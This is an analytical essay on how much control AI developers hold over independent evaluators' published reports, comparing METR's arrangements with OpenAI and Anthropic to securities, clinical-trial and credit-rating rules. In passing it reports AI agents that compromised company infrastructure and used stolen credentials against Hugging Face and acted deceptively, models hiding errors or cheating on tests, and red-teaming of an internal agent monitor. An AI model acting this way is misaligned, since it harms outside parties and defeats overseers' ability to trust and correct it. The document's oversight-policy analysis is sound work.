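- A firm that stops covering a company must promptly tell its customers. It must also issue a final report with a final rating or, if that is impracticable, give its reason for stopping. A silent exit would break this rule.
- A firm that distributes another organization's research must label it so that nobody is confused about who prepared it. System cards often leave readers unsure.
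- A report with a rating must show what percentage of all the securities the firm rates are "buy", "hold" and "sell". Investors can then see whether the firm almost never recommends selling.

FINRA can punish firms that ignore its rules. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241*, a page of compliance news, lists a $2.5 million fine against Deutsche Bank for failures of disclosure and supervision in its research. But the rule binds the brokerage firm, not the companies its analysts cover. It protects analysts from retaliation by their colleagues, but a company that is offended by their research can still refuse to talk to them.

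### Clinical trials

Drug companies that pay university and hospital researchers to test a drug also supply it, much as an AI developer supplies the model to outside evaluators. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or limit their freedom to analyze the data and publish when and where they choose. A sponsor's veto over publication is incompatible with this advice. The recommendations are not law, but a journal can reject a paper whose authors ignored them.

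Universities put the same idea into their contracts with sponsors. A sponsor commonly gets 30 to 60 days to read a manuscript and can ask for a delay to apply for a patent. It may require the researchers to remove its confidential information, which usually does not include the trial results. When the time runs out, the researchers may publish even if the sponsor has not replied.

OpenAI's contract excerpts differ on both points. They treat an evaluator's own results as confidential, and they require written approval without setting a deadline, so OpenAI could block a report by not answering. The treatment of results is probably the more important difference, because a trial sponsor that can protect only the information it supplied cannot keep the researchers' findings confidential.

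Medical journals also make missing reports easier to notice. The editors' committee requires researchers to list a trial in a public register before they enroll the first patient. If a sponsor then withholds the results, outsiders can at least see that a registered trial has no paper, but nobody keeps such a register of AI evaluations.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. They resemble AI evaluators more than stock analysts do, because the organizations they rate often pay them and give them confidential information. Under the EU's Regulation 1060/2009, as amended in 2013, an agency must tell the rated organization about a rating at least a full working day before publication. The notice must include the main grounds for the rating so that the organization can point out factual errors, but the agency decides whether anything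 needs correcting.

An issuer could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire only the most generous, without mentioning the others. To discourage this, EU rules also require agencies to disclose debt instruments submitted to them for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer never hires them for a final one.

American and European rules differ on whether the company should see the conclusion before publication. FINRA bars analysts from showing a company their rating, while the EU requires a rating agency to explain its rating to the company in advance. A company that sees the conclusion can point out a wrong inference, which it couldn't do from isolated facts alone, but it can also lobby against the conclusion. The EU limits this lobbying by giving the company only a day's notice. METR's courtesy draft of the Frontier Risk Report was closer to the European approach,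 but gave a week's notice.

### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

A financial analyst can write about a listed company without its permission, using the accounts it must publish by law. US rules also largely prevent companies from giving analysts important news before everyone else gets it, so analysts have little confidential information that a company could ask them to remove from a report. An AI evaluator needs confidential information to do its job and can get it only from the developer.

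No regulator grants evaluators access to unreleased models or sets the terms of that access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically grant access through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have presumably seen some of these contracts.

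Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The comparison is fair for working conditions, but a bank examiner works for a regulator, and a bank cannot end the examination because it dislikes the findings, whereas METR's team works at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation.

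Publication can also do more harm in AI. Leaked sales figures lose a company money, but an evaluator's description of a working method for getting past a model's biological safeguards could help someone make a weapon, and nobody can recall it. The evaluator would often have discovered the method, so a rule that protected only the developer's secrets, as in clinical trials, would not cover it. An AI developer can therefore reasonably object to more than a drug company can.

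Attackers also target evaluators that hold secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole an API key for public models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and increased its security spending.

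These risks justify restrictions on dangerous details and some caution about what a developer shares with evaluators. They are a much weaker reason to let the developer control the evaluators' conclusions. A reader who learns that a model's safeguards are weak gets a hint about which model to attack, but still has to find the method.

### Six tests for editorial control

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without undue influence on an auditor's conclusions. Six questions help to show whether a particular arrangement achieves this:

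1. What may the developer object to?
2. Who has the last word?
3. Is there a deadline for the developer's reply?
4. Does the developer see the conclusions or only the facts?
5. Does the evaluator disclose the changes that the developer required?
6. May the evaluator say that the developer blocked a report?

A developer generally has editorial control if it makes the final decision about anything in the report other than specific secrets and dangerous details. It can propose factual corrections, but the evaluator has to decide whether to accept them, because the two will disagree about what is a fact.

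The contract also has to be specific about what counts as secret. If it protects "any non-public information", the developer can remove nearly everything an evaluator learned from inside the company. A list of defined categories, such as model architecture and customer data, gives the evaluator grounds to argue that a passage falls outside them.

A developer that may object only to the disclosure of trade secrets can still control when a report is published if the evaluator must wait for its reply and the reply has no deadline. The developer could delay a report on a new model until after the launch without making an improper objection. A deadline solves this problem only if the evaluator may publish when it expires.

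Letting the developer see the conclusions before publication is the weakest sign of control. The EU requires credit rating agencies to show issuers their ratings in advance, and the agencies still decide the ratings. Early access to the conclusions matters more when the evaluator depends on the developer for future access to its models, because the developer can then apply pressure without any formal power.

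The disclosure tests concern what readers can detect. If a developer can veto a report but the evaluator may announce the veto, the developer still has editorial control, though using it would hurt the developer's reputation. If the evaluator must keep the veto secret, readers won't know to trust the published reports less.

These tests concern the powers a developer has over a report, not how it uses them. A reader of one report usually knows little about how the developer treated other reports, but the contract terms apply to all of them. The tests may still seem harsh on Anthropic, which held a veto but let METR publish severe criticism.

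### The tests applied to six arrangements

The row for Anthropic's written policy combines the Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 with the terms Anthropic described in October for METR's embedded team. According to Сизов, Anthropic said it could not veto publication and could require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, attorney-client privileged material and information about its models' architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

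| Arrangement | Grounds for objection | Last word | Deadline for the developer | Sees conclusions? | Changes disclosed? | May the evaluator say it was blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | No limit stated | OpenAI | None stated | Yes | No right stated | Apparently only with OpenAI's permission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Informally, confidentiality; by contract, also risk conclusions that use non-public information | OpenAI, except on parts that use only public information | Unknown | Yes | METR said its conclusions and tone did not change; its right to list changes is unknown | Unknown |
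| Anthropic's veto, spring 2026 | No limit stated, though mainly sensitive information | Anthropic | Unknown | Yes | Yes, for redactions | Unknown, but METR could say that a review was under way |
| Anthropic's written policy, with the October 2026 terms | Confidential information in preset categories | Anthropic on redactions, the evaluator on the rest | Unknown | Apparently yes | Yes, and METR may criticize redactions | No veto to report |
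| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Any non-public information about the company | The company on its own information, METR on the text | One week's notice of the draft; unknown for redactions | Yes | Only those METR considered highly relevant | No approval right, but METR would not disclose a company's exit |
| Summaries in system cards | Usually no limit | Usually the developer | Unknown | Yes | Usually unknown | Unknown |

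OpenAI had editorial control under the contract excerpts, and so did Anthropic in the spring of 2026, because each could refuse a report for any reason. Readers were better off under Anthropic's terms, because they would have noticed that METR's review had not appeared.

GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify because OpenAI's informal understanding with METR amounts to ordinary review, but the contract gave OpenAI editorial control over conclusions about risk that relied on inside information. The contract should count for more, since OpenAI could enforce it. The "unknown" on disclosure is less worrying than it looks because Sato was able to list what METR had redacted from the GPT-5 report, so OpenAI has at least tolerated such disclosures.

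METR controlled the text of the Frontier Risk Report, but not which facts it received. No company could rewrite a conclusion, but a company could avoid a damaging finding about itself by withdrawing silently.

Developers nearly always control the summaries of evaluators' work in their own system cards. METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 was an exception, because METR had final say over it. Developer control isn't improper in itself, but it becomes a problem when the summary is the only public account of the evaluator's work.

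Anthropic's written terms come closest to ordinary review, but it is unclear whether they governed the most important report so far. In October, Anthropic described narrow categories of redaction. Three weeks later, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from its assessment of AI research at the company. METR had begun that work in August, so older terms may have applied. Or the categories may be broader than they appear and include anything that could help a competitor.

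### A true finding that needs secret evidence

Suppose an evaluator correctly concludes that a developer's models are improving much faster than the public believes. The evidence is internal benchmark results and figures on computing power, which would help other companies catch up if published. The developer has a good reason to redact that evidence, but should it also be able to remove the conclusion?

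OpenAI could have done so under its contract for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation if the conclusion concerned risk. Anthropic apparently could not in November, when METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Brinsa called the result "the verdict without the evidence".

A developer can reasonably argue for removing the conclusion along with the evidence. Readers cannot check an alarming claim whose evidence is secret, and the developer cannot rebut the claim without revealing the information it wants to protect. Cotra makes a related argument that the field cannot develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

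If the developer removes the conclusion as well as the evidence, readers no longer know that an informed outsider was worried, and they have no reason to ask for the evidence. Only the developer can end the secrecy. If it thinks the evaluator misread the data, it can publish some of the data or show it to another expert. The evaluator should therefore be free to publish the conclusion and say that the evidence is missing.

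The exception is a conclusion that itself reveals the secret. Suppose the evaluator wants to write that a model started to deceive users after the developer adopted an unpublished training method. The developer can fairly ask the evaluator to leave out the method. The evaluator could keep the finding by writing that the deception appeared after a change in training. If the developer instead proposed "performance varied between versions", it would be using confidentiality to change the conclusion.

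Redacting evidence can mislead readers even if the conclusion stays in the report, especially when the redactions mostly affect one side of the argument. In an invented example, an evaluator has six independent pieces of evidence. Four are each three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, and the other two each favor safety by the same ratio. Starting from even odds, all six together give odds of 3⁴ / 3² = 9 to 1 that the model is dangerous, or a probability of 90%.

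| What readers see | Evidence of danger | Evidence of safety | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 2 | 90% |
| After three redactions from both sides | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| After three redactions, all of evidence of danger | 1 | 2 | 25% |

The last two rows have the same number of redactions, and the developer may have had a legitimate reason for each one. But in the last case, a reader who weighed only the visible evidence would conclude that the model was probably safe. A reader who trusted the evaluator's stated conclusion would avoid this mistake, but the evaluator would seem to be contradicting its own evidence.

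The evaluator can reduce the problem by saying which conclusion the redacted evidence supports. But METR found in November that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the information, so readers may still not know what the evidence supports, even when the developer cooperates and the evaluator is careful.

By the six tests, Anthropic did not control METR's conclusion in November, but it had a great deal of power over how convincing that conclusion was.

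### A factual correction that softens a conclusion

Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft report that a model hid errors from its users in 12 of 200 test runs, and calls this a "serious pattern". The developer reads the draft and supplies logs showing that in 7 of the 12 runs, a faulty tool had returned a success message, so the model had no error to hide. The rate falls from 6% to 2.5%, and the evaluator replaces "serious pattern" with "occasional problem".

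The developer softened the conclusion without exercising editorial control, because it objected to a fact, offered evidence that the evaluator could check, and left the evaluator to choose the new wording. Refusing the correction would have made the report worse. If the developer then insisted on "isolated" instead of "occasional", it would be arguing about a judgment rather than a fact. It could suggest the change, as long as the evaluator was free to ignore it.

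Evaluators do change more than figures in response to comments. After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and improved some of the methodology in their October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, but they kept their conclusions. A useful review should work this way, though Anthropic also held a veto at the time.

More subtly, a developer may correct only the errors that hurt it. A draft might have ten factual errors, five that make the model look worse than it is and five that make it look better. If the developer points out only the first five, every correction is true, but the final report is more biased than the draft. METR noticed a similar problem in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, because following up only with employees whose answers implied more risk could push the result toward less risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic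 had put strong pressure on those employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

None of the six tests catches selective correction, because the developer influences the report through the errors it chooses not to mention. An evaluator can look for errors in both directions itself, or ask the developer to confirm that it has reported every error it noticed. If the developer had kept quiet about errors that favored it, that confirmation would at least be a false statement rather than an omission.

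METR's May review involved a different kind of correction, to the developer's own document. Anthropic planned to correct the survey result that had counted a missing answer as negative, so METR prepared an updated review that assumed the correction.

METR's summary changed more in that review than the correction might suggest. METR originally reported a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, but in the updated summary it wrote that it "did not have any issues" with the presentation. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both versions. However, the updated summary mentions the missing answer only in a footnote, where METR said it assumed that Anthropic would correct its report.

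Anthropic did nothing wrong by correcting its report, and METR's new wording fits the corrected text. Publishing only the updated review would be risky, because a developer could then make a weak claim, wait for an outsider to find the flaw, fix it and receive a clean review. METR avoided this by publishing both versions and explaining the differences. This was more open than FINRA's rule requires of brokerage firms, which have to justify a changed rating only to their own legal or compliance staff.

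## The case for approval rights and proposals to narrow them

Developers have serious reasons, some concerning safety as well as business, to want final approval of an evaluator's report. Most of these reasons justify only removing particular passages. The main argument for letting developers block a whole report is that they may then be willing to show the evaluator more.

### Why a developer might want the last word

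An evaluator can still publish a report a month later if the developer wrongly holds it back, but can't make a training method or a way around a model's safeguards secret again after publishing it. When the two sides disagree about whether a passage is dangerous, it is therefore reasonable to leave it out until they settle the question, and an approval right guarantees that this happens.

Evaluators can also misjudge what is sensitive. A contract can list protected categories, but the list will miss any secret its drafters didn't foresee. A general approval right covers those secrets, which is probably the best argument for preferring it to a fixed list.

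Commercial secrets can matter for safety too. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. If Amodei is right, publishing a method that speeds up AI research could do harm whichever company used it. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more.

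A more practical argument is that approval rights can let a company show evaluators documents that its lawyers would otherwise withhold. Even if the company blocks the report, its staff will have heard the criticism and can fix the problem. METR attributes OpenAI's right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report to "the sensitive information shared" for the evaluation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a current stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns, and evaluators then lack the information they need. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, published the paper with support from Google.

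### Where redaction would be enough

Hurel and colleagues divide the security risks of outside access into seven categories: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, compromised credentials and access that persists for too long. A published report could plausibly contribute to three of these, by exposing a secret, describing a jailbreak or helping someone reconstruct a capability. Reviewing a draft doesn't prevent someone from stealing an evaluator's password. Developers have to handle that risk by controlling access, for instance by limiting who has it and for how long.

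A right to redact would deal with the three risks a report can create. It also addresses the worry about irreversible mistakes, because the developer can remove a disputed passage first and argue about it later. The contract could include a catch-all for unforeseen secrets, provided the developer has to explain what harm the passage would do. A veto would also let the developer block criticism that contains no secrets, and an evaluator's poor judgment about secrets doesn't justify giving the developer that power.

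A possible exception is a report on a model whose existence is secret, since no redaction could hide what the report is about. The evaluator could usually wait to publish until the company announces the model. Waiting wouldn't help if the company only ever used the model internally, but the evaluator could still publish a more general finding about the company's internal systems.

Dangerous details that the evaluator discovers are a separate problem. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats withholding them as the evaluator's decision. ISED is Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, and its guidance belongs to a series by an international network of government AI institutes. It recommends as much transparency as possible, with three exceptions:

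- datasets with dangerous contents, such as questions about making weapons
- findings from adversarial testing that would help attackers
- test questions that could end up in a later model's training data and spoil the test.

The evaluator can describe how it built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with some synthetic examples, instead of releasing it. ISED also varies the level of detail by audience. An evaluator that finds a jailbreak can send the full method to the developer or a government institute and give the public only a high-level description.

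The three exceptions don't include a developer's trade secrets. ISED's approach would therefore fit well with a narrow right for the developer to redact information that would help competitors, while the evaluator withholds anything that would help an attacker. This requires evaluators that can keep secrets, which the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) are meant to ensure. No rules prevent every mistake, so it still makes sense for the developer to read the draft.

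### What a veto costs the public

The main objection to approval rights is that the public cannot rely on a finding that the developer could have suppressed. Approval rights can hide bad news, and they also make honest good news less valuable. If an evaluator correctly concludes that a model is safe, a reader who knows that the developer could have blocked the opposite conclusion has to discount the report, even if the developer never considered blocking anything.

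An approval right therefore reduces the credibility the developer gains from an outside evaluation. A company confident in its model should be more willing to give up the veto. But keeping it is only weak evidence that the company expects bad news, because company lawyers tend to keep any right when doing so has no downside for them.

Another objection, made by a METR staff member on Planned Obsolescence, is that current norms force evaluators to "justify in advance" every piece of information they want to make public. That is a heavy burden in a young field, where nobody yet knows which facts will matter. An outside researcher might notice a pattern in internal figures that METR had missed, but only if the figures were public. The staff member would prefer total research transparency, which would make rules for AI companies much simpler to work out and enforce.

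Total transparency conflicts with the worry that published methods would speed up competitors, and the post doesn't seem to present it as something companies will adopt soon. But the point about justification also applies to more modest rules. For example, a contract could let the evaluator publish anything the developer has not shown to be harmful, instead of only what the developer has approved.

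Approval also takes time. Brundage and colleagues point out that some conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to expire when those assumptions stop being true. If a developer has no deadline for approving a report, the findings could expire before the report is released.

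They also note that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, the hackers a company hires to test its security. This weakens the claim that developers will share secrets only if they control what evaluators publish. However, penetration testers and potential buyers normally keep what they find to themselves, and a financial auditor usually publishes a short opinion in a standard form. These examples show that companies will share secrets under strict confidentiality, but not that they would share as much with someone who plans to publish a long, critical report.

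### Does independence cost access?

If a veto does get evaluators more access, the public could end up better informed despite the objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has ten serious problems. An evaluator working under a veto sees enough internal material to find eight of them, and one working without a veto finds six. If developers block a quarter of the adverse findings, the public learns of six problems with or without the veto. If they block less than that, the public learns more under the veto. If they block half, it learns of only four problems.

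The developer learns of all eight problems under the veto, including any it blocks from publication. A veto could therefore help fix problems but leave the public less informed. The example also makes the veto look better than it is in one way, because it assumes that readers fully believe the published findings.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of *b*, but the share doesn't matter if evaluators get just as much information without a veto, because the veto then has no advantage for the public. This is why METR's experience with the Frontier Risk Report is important. METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a process with "more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence" than earlier outside evaluations. This at least disproves the claim that a developer will never give an evaluator both more access to information and more editorial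 independence.

METR's other work points in the same direction, although the comparison is rough:

| METR's work | Access | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Too little for a proper evaluation | METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with raw chains of thought, and internal information | Redaction, but no right to approve the report |
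| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, raw chain of thought and questionnaire answers | Approval required |
| AI research at Anthropic, fall 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Redaction, apparently without a veto |

According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had the least access when it had the least freedom to publish. It had the most access when the developer apparently had no veto. If evaluators had to give up a lot of access to stay independent, we would expect a different pattern.

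Despite this pattern, independence may still reduce access. Between 2023 and 2026, METR became better known and the models became more dangerous, and either change could have persuaded companies to offer both more access and better terms. They might have offered still more access if they had kept a veto. Testing this would require comparing what the same company shares with and without a veto.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 comes closest to such a comparison. For the pilot, it answered a METR questionnaire without the right to approve the public report. For GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, it gave METR updated answers to key claims from the same questionnaire but required approval. The sensitivity of the information therefore can't fully explain the stricter terms. Perhaps OpenAI was more cautious because the second report concerned a single named product around its launch, or perhaps its staff simply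 used the standard contract.

The pilot has other weaknesses as evidence. The companies volunteered, so it provides little information about developers that would refuse to take part without a veto. They could leave quietly, which made joining less risky than under a binding arrangement. They could also redact any non-public information about themselves, which may have made them more willing to share it. METR can compare its access during the pilot with what it had before, but not with what the companies withheld.

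In the fall, Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence but not its conclusions. This suggests that developers may be willing to give evaluators both deep access and freedom to state their conclusions, as long as the evidence stays private. If so, developers lose little by giving up the veto, and redactions will be harder to negotiate than the veto.

### The Hugging Face investigation

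Access and independence can also both be limited. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were working on hacking tasks compromised some of the company's infrastructure and used stolen credentials against Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

LessWrong readers listed the report's constraints. The investigators could examine only activity from July 7 to July 13 and answer only seven agreed questions. They could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had also removed its own researchers' access to that model. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, though OpenAI invited the investigators back twice for more data and experiments.

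The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, and interview staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI's terms suited a narrower investigation.

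One LessWrong reader argued that OpenAI had "broad editorial control", partly because it could redact the report and could refuse to invite the investigators back. Developers can refuse to invite investigators back under any voluntary arrangement, including one without a veto. The reader also complained that OpenAI got good publicity from an "independent" investigation without submitting to a truly independent one. Another reader thought OpenAI might have been protecting research secrets about the main model, which could explain the missing access but not the short list of questions.

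The investigators also depended on OpenAI's tools. They used roughly $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, because there were too many transcripts for people to read in the time they had. That model had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the investigators judged the AI analysis substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent's behavior was plainly malicious and deceptive. They disclosed the problem, but an evaluator that needs the developer's model to read the evidence is not fully independent, even if it can publish whatever it likes.

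METR doesn't seem to have lost its access by criticizing OpenAI. It reported GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating. Later, in October, it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's proposals

METR wants to limit future publication reviews to redactions, as its November terms with Anthropic apparently did. This would narrow the developer's power but not remove it, because METR doesn't claim a right to overrule a redaction.

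METR also proposes that developers regularly produce evidence about loss of control and share it with METR. It divides the subject into three questions. The first is whether a company's internal incidents reveal misaligned models, and whether its training might be masking worse problems. The second is whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third is how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress.

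In its 2025 progress report, METR set a goal of producing the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk. It designed the Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically, separately from product launches. Regular assessments would make approval rights less useful to developers even if the contracts stayed the same. Readers who expect a report every six months notice if one is missing, and a company has less reason to hurry or delay a report that isn't tied to a product launch.

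A report on several companies is harder for any one of them to block, although METR's pilot showed that each can still remove facts about itself. The larger problem is that METR's proposal relies on METR, which has limited staff. A company that disliked METR's reports could also still decline the next assessment.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

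- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

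The levels measure what the auditor could verify, not how much of the report the public can read. The paper would allow auditors and companies to release summarized or redacted versions to outsiders and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. It recommends that public reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

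Under this proposal, an audit could have a high assurance level but a very thin public report. The label would still help, because readers could see that the auditor had examined a lot of evidence. Sending the full text to a regulator would help more, because someone other than the developer could then judge whether the redactions were fair.

The paper's proposals for auditors may limit approval rights more than the levels would. It calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot choose an auditor for its leniency, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Such a body could forbid accredited evaluators to sign contracts that give developers a veto, much as FINRA's rule binds brokerage firms rather than the companies they write about. Developers could then no longer pressure a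 strict evaluator by threatening to hire a more accommodating one, unless they were willing to use an evaluator without accreditation.

### RUSI and the Frontier Model Forum

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. Their main product is a matrix that rates the severity of each security risk for six types of evaluator access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure. They then assign countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. They also call for shared terms for levels of access and for regular feedback as threats change.

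The paper bears on approval rights only indirectly, since it proposes no rule about who controls an evaluator's report. A developer that trusts an evaluator's security has less reason to demand a veto as a safeguard. Google's support for the work suggests that at least one developer wants to solve the security problem. If companies adopted the framework and still insisted on vetoes, security would be a less convincing explanation.

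The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' view. It lists "independence of judgment" among the traits of an effective assessment, but describes developers bringing in assessors at the stages and levels of depth most likely to produce useful results. It also notes that full replication may be impossible when disclosing the methods would reveal sensitive information. The report describes what member companies do or have considered and does not prescribe standards, so it does not commit any company to letting an assessor publish.

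The Forum's report suggests a useful distinction between assessors who check a developer's safety claims and those who supply expertise or staff the developer lacks, for example by designing a specialized biology test. A developer can reasonably control what specialists publish when they are in effect part of its team. Its case for control is much weaker when it cites an assessment as outside confirmation that its model is safe, because the assessment is only worth citing if the assessor could have said otherwise.

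The Forum also recommends repeated feedback between reviewers and developers when reviewers examine a whole safety argument. Such feedback can improve a review, as METR's correspondence with Anthropic did, and it doesn't require giving the developer power over the final text.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Its voluntary Code of Practice (2025) offers a way to comply. Appendix 3.4 of the code calls for evaluators to have enough time, relevant information and adequate access to the model, and is the source of the 20-business-day guideline.

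Appendix 3.5 commits companies to bringing in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets. To protect the integrity of the tests, the company may not store or analyze the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission. This rule makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train on them, but it doesn't stop the company from editing the report.

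Neither appendix gives evaluators a right to publish. The Code comes closest in Measure 7.4, which covers the report a company must send to the EU's AI Office. The company must include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. This protects evaluators from having the company release their work without their consent, but it doesn't cancel a contract that requires them to get the company's consent before publishing.

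California's SB 53 (2025) regulates what developers publish but not their contracts with evaluators. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must describe outside evaluators' involvement and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as it safely can. This rule for developers' own reports is stricter than the disclosure terms companies had to accept in METR's pilot, where METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

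SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that reversed an evaluator's finding in its summary would be taking a legal risk. It would be harder to prove that a summary misled readers by leaving a finding out. The law's whistleblower protections cover the developer's own employees who work on serious safety risks, and don't permit an outside evaluator to break an NDA.

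Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would go further. Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. A legal duty to admit evaluators would undercut the strongest practical argument for a veto, because developers could no longer respond to independent reports by refusing access, though they could still dispute which documents evaluators may see. But unless the law also let evaluators publish their conclusions after a fixed period, with or without the developer's approval, a company could admit them as required and still write a veto into the contract.
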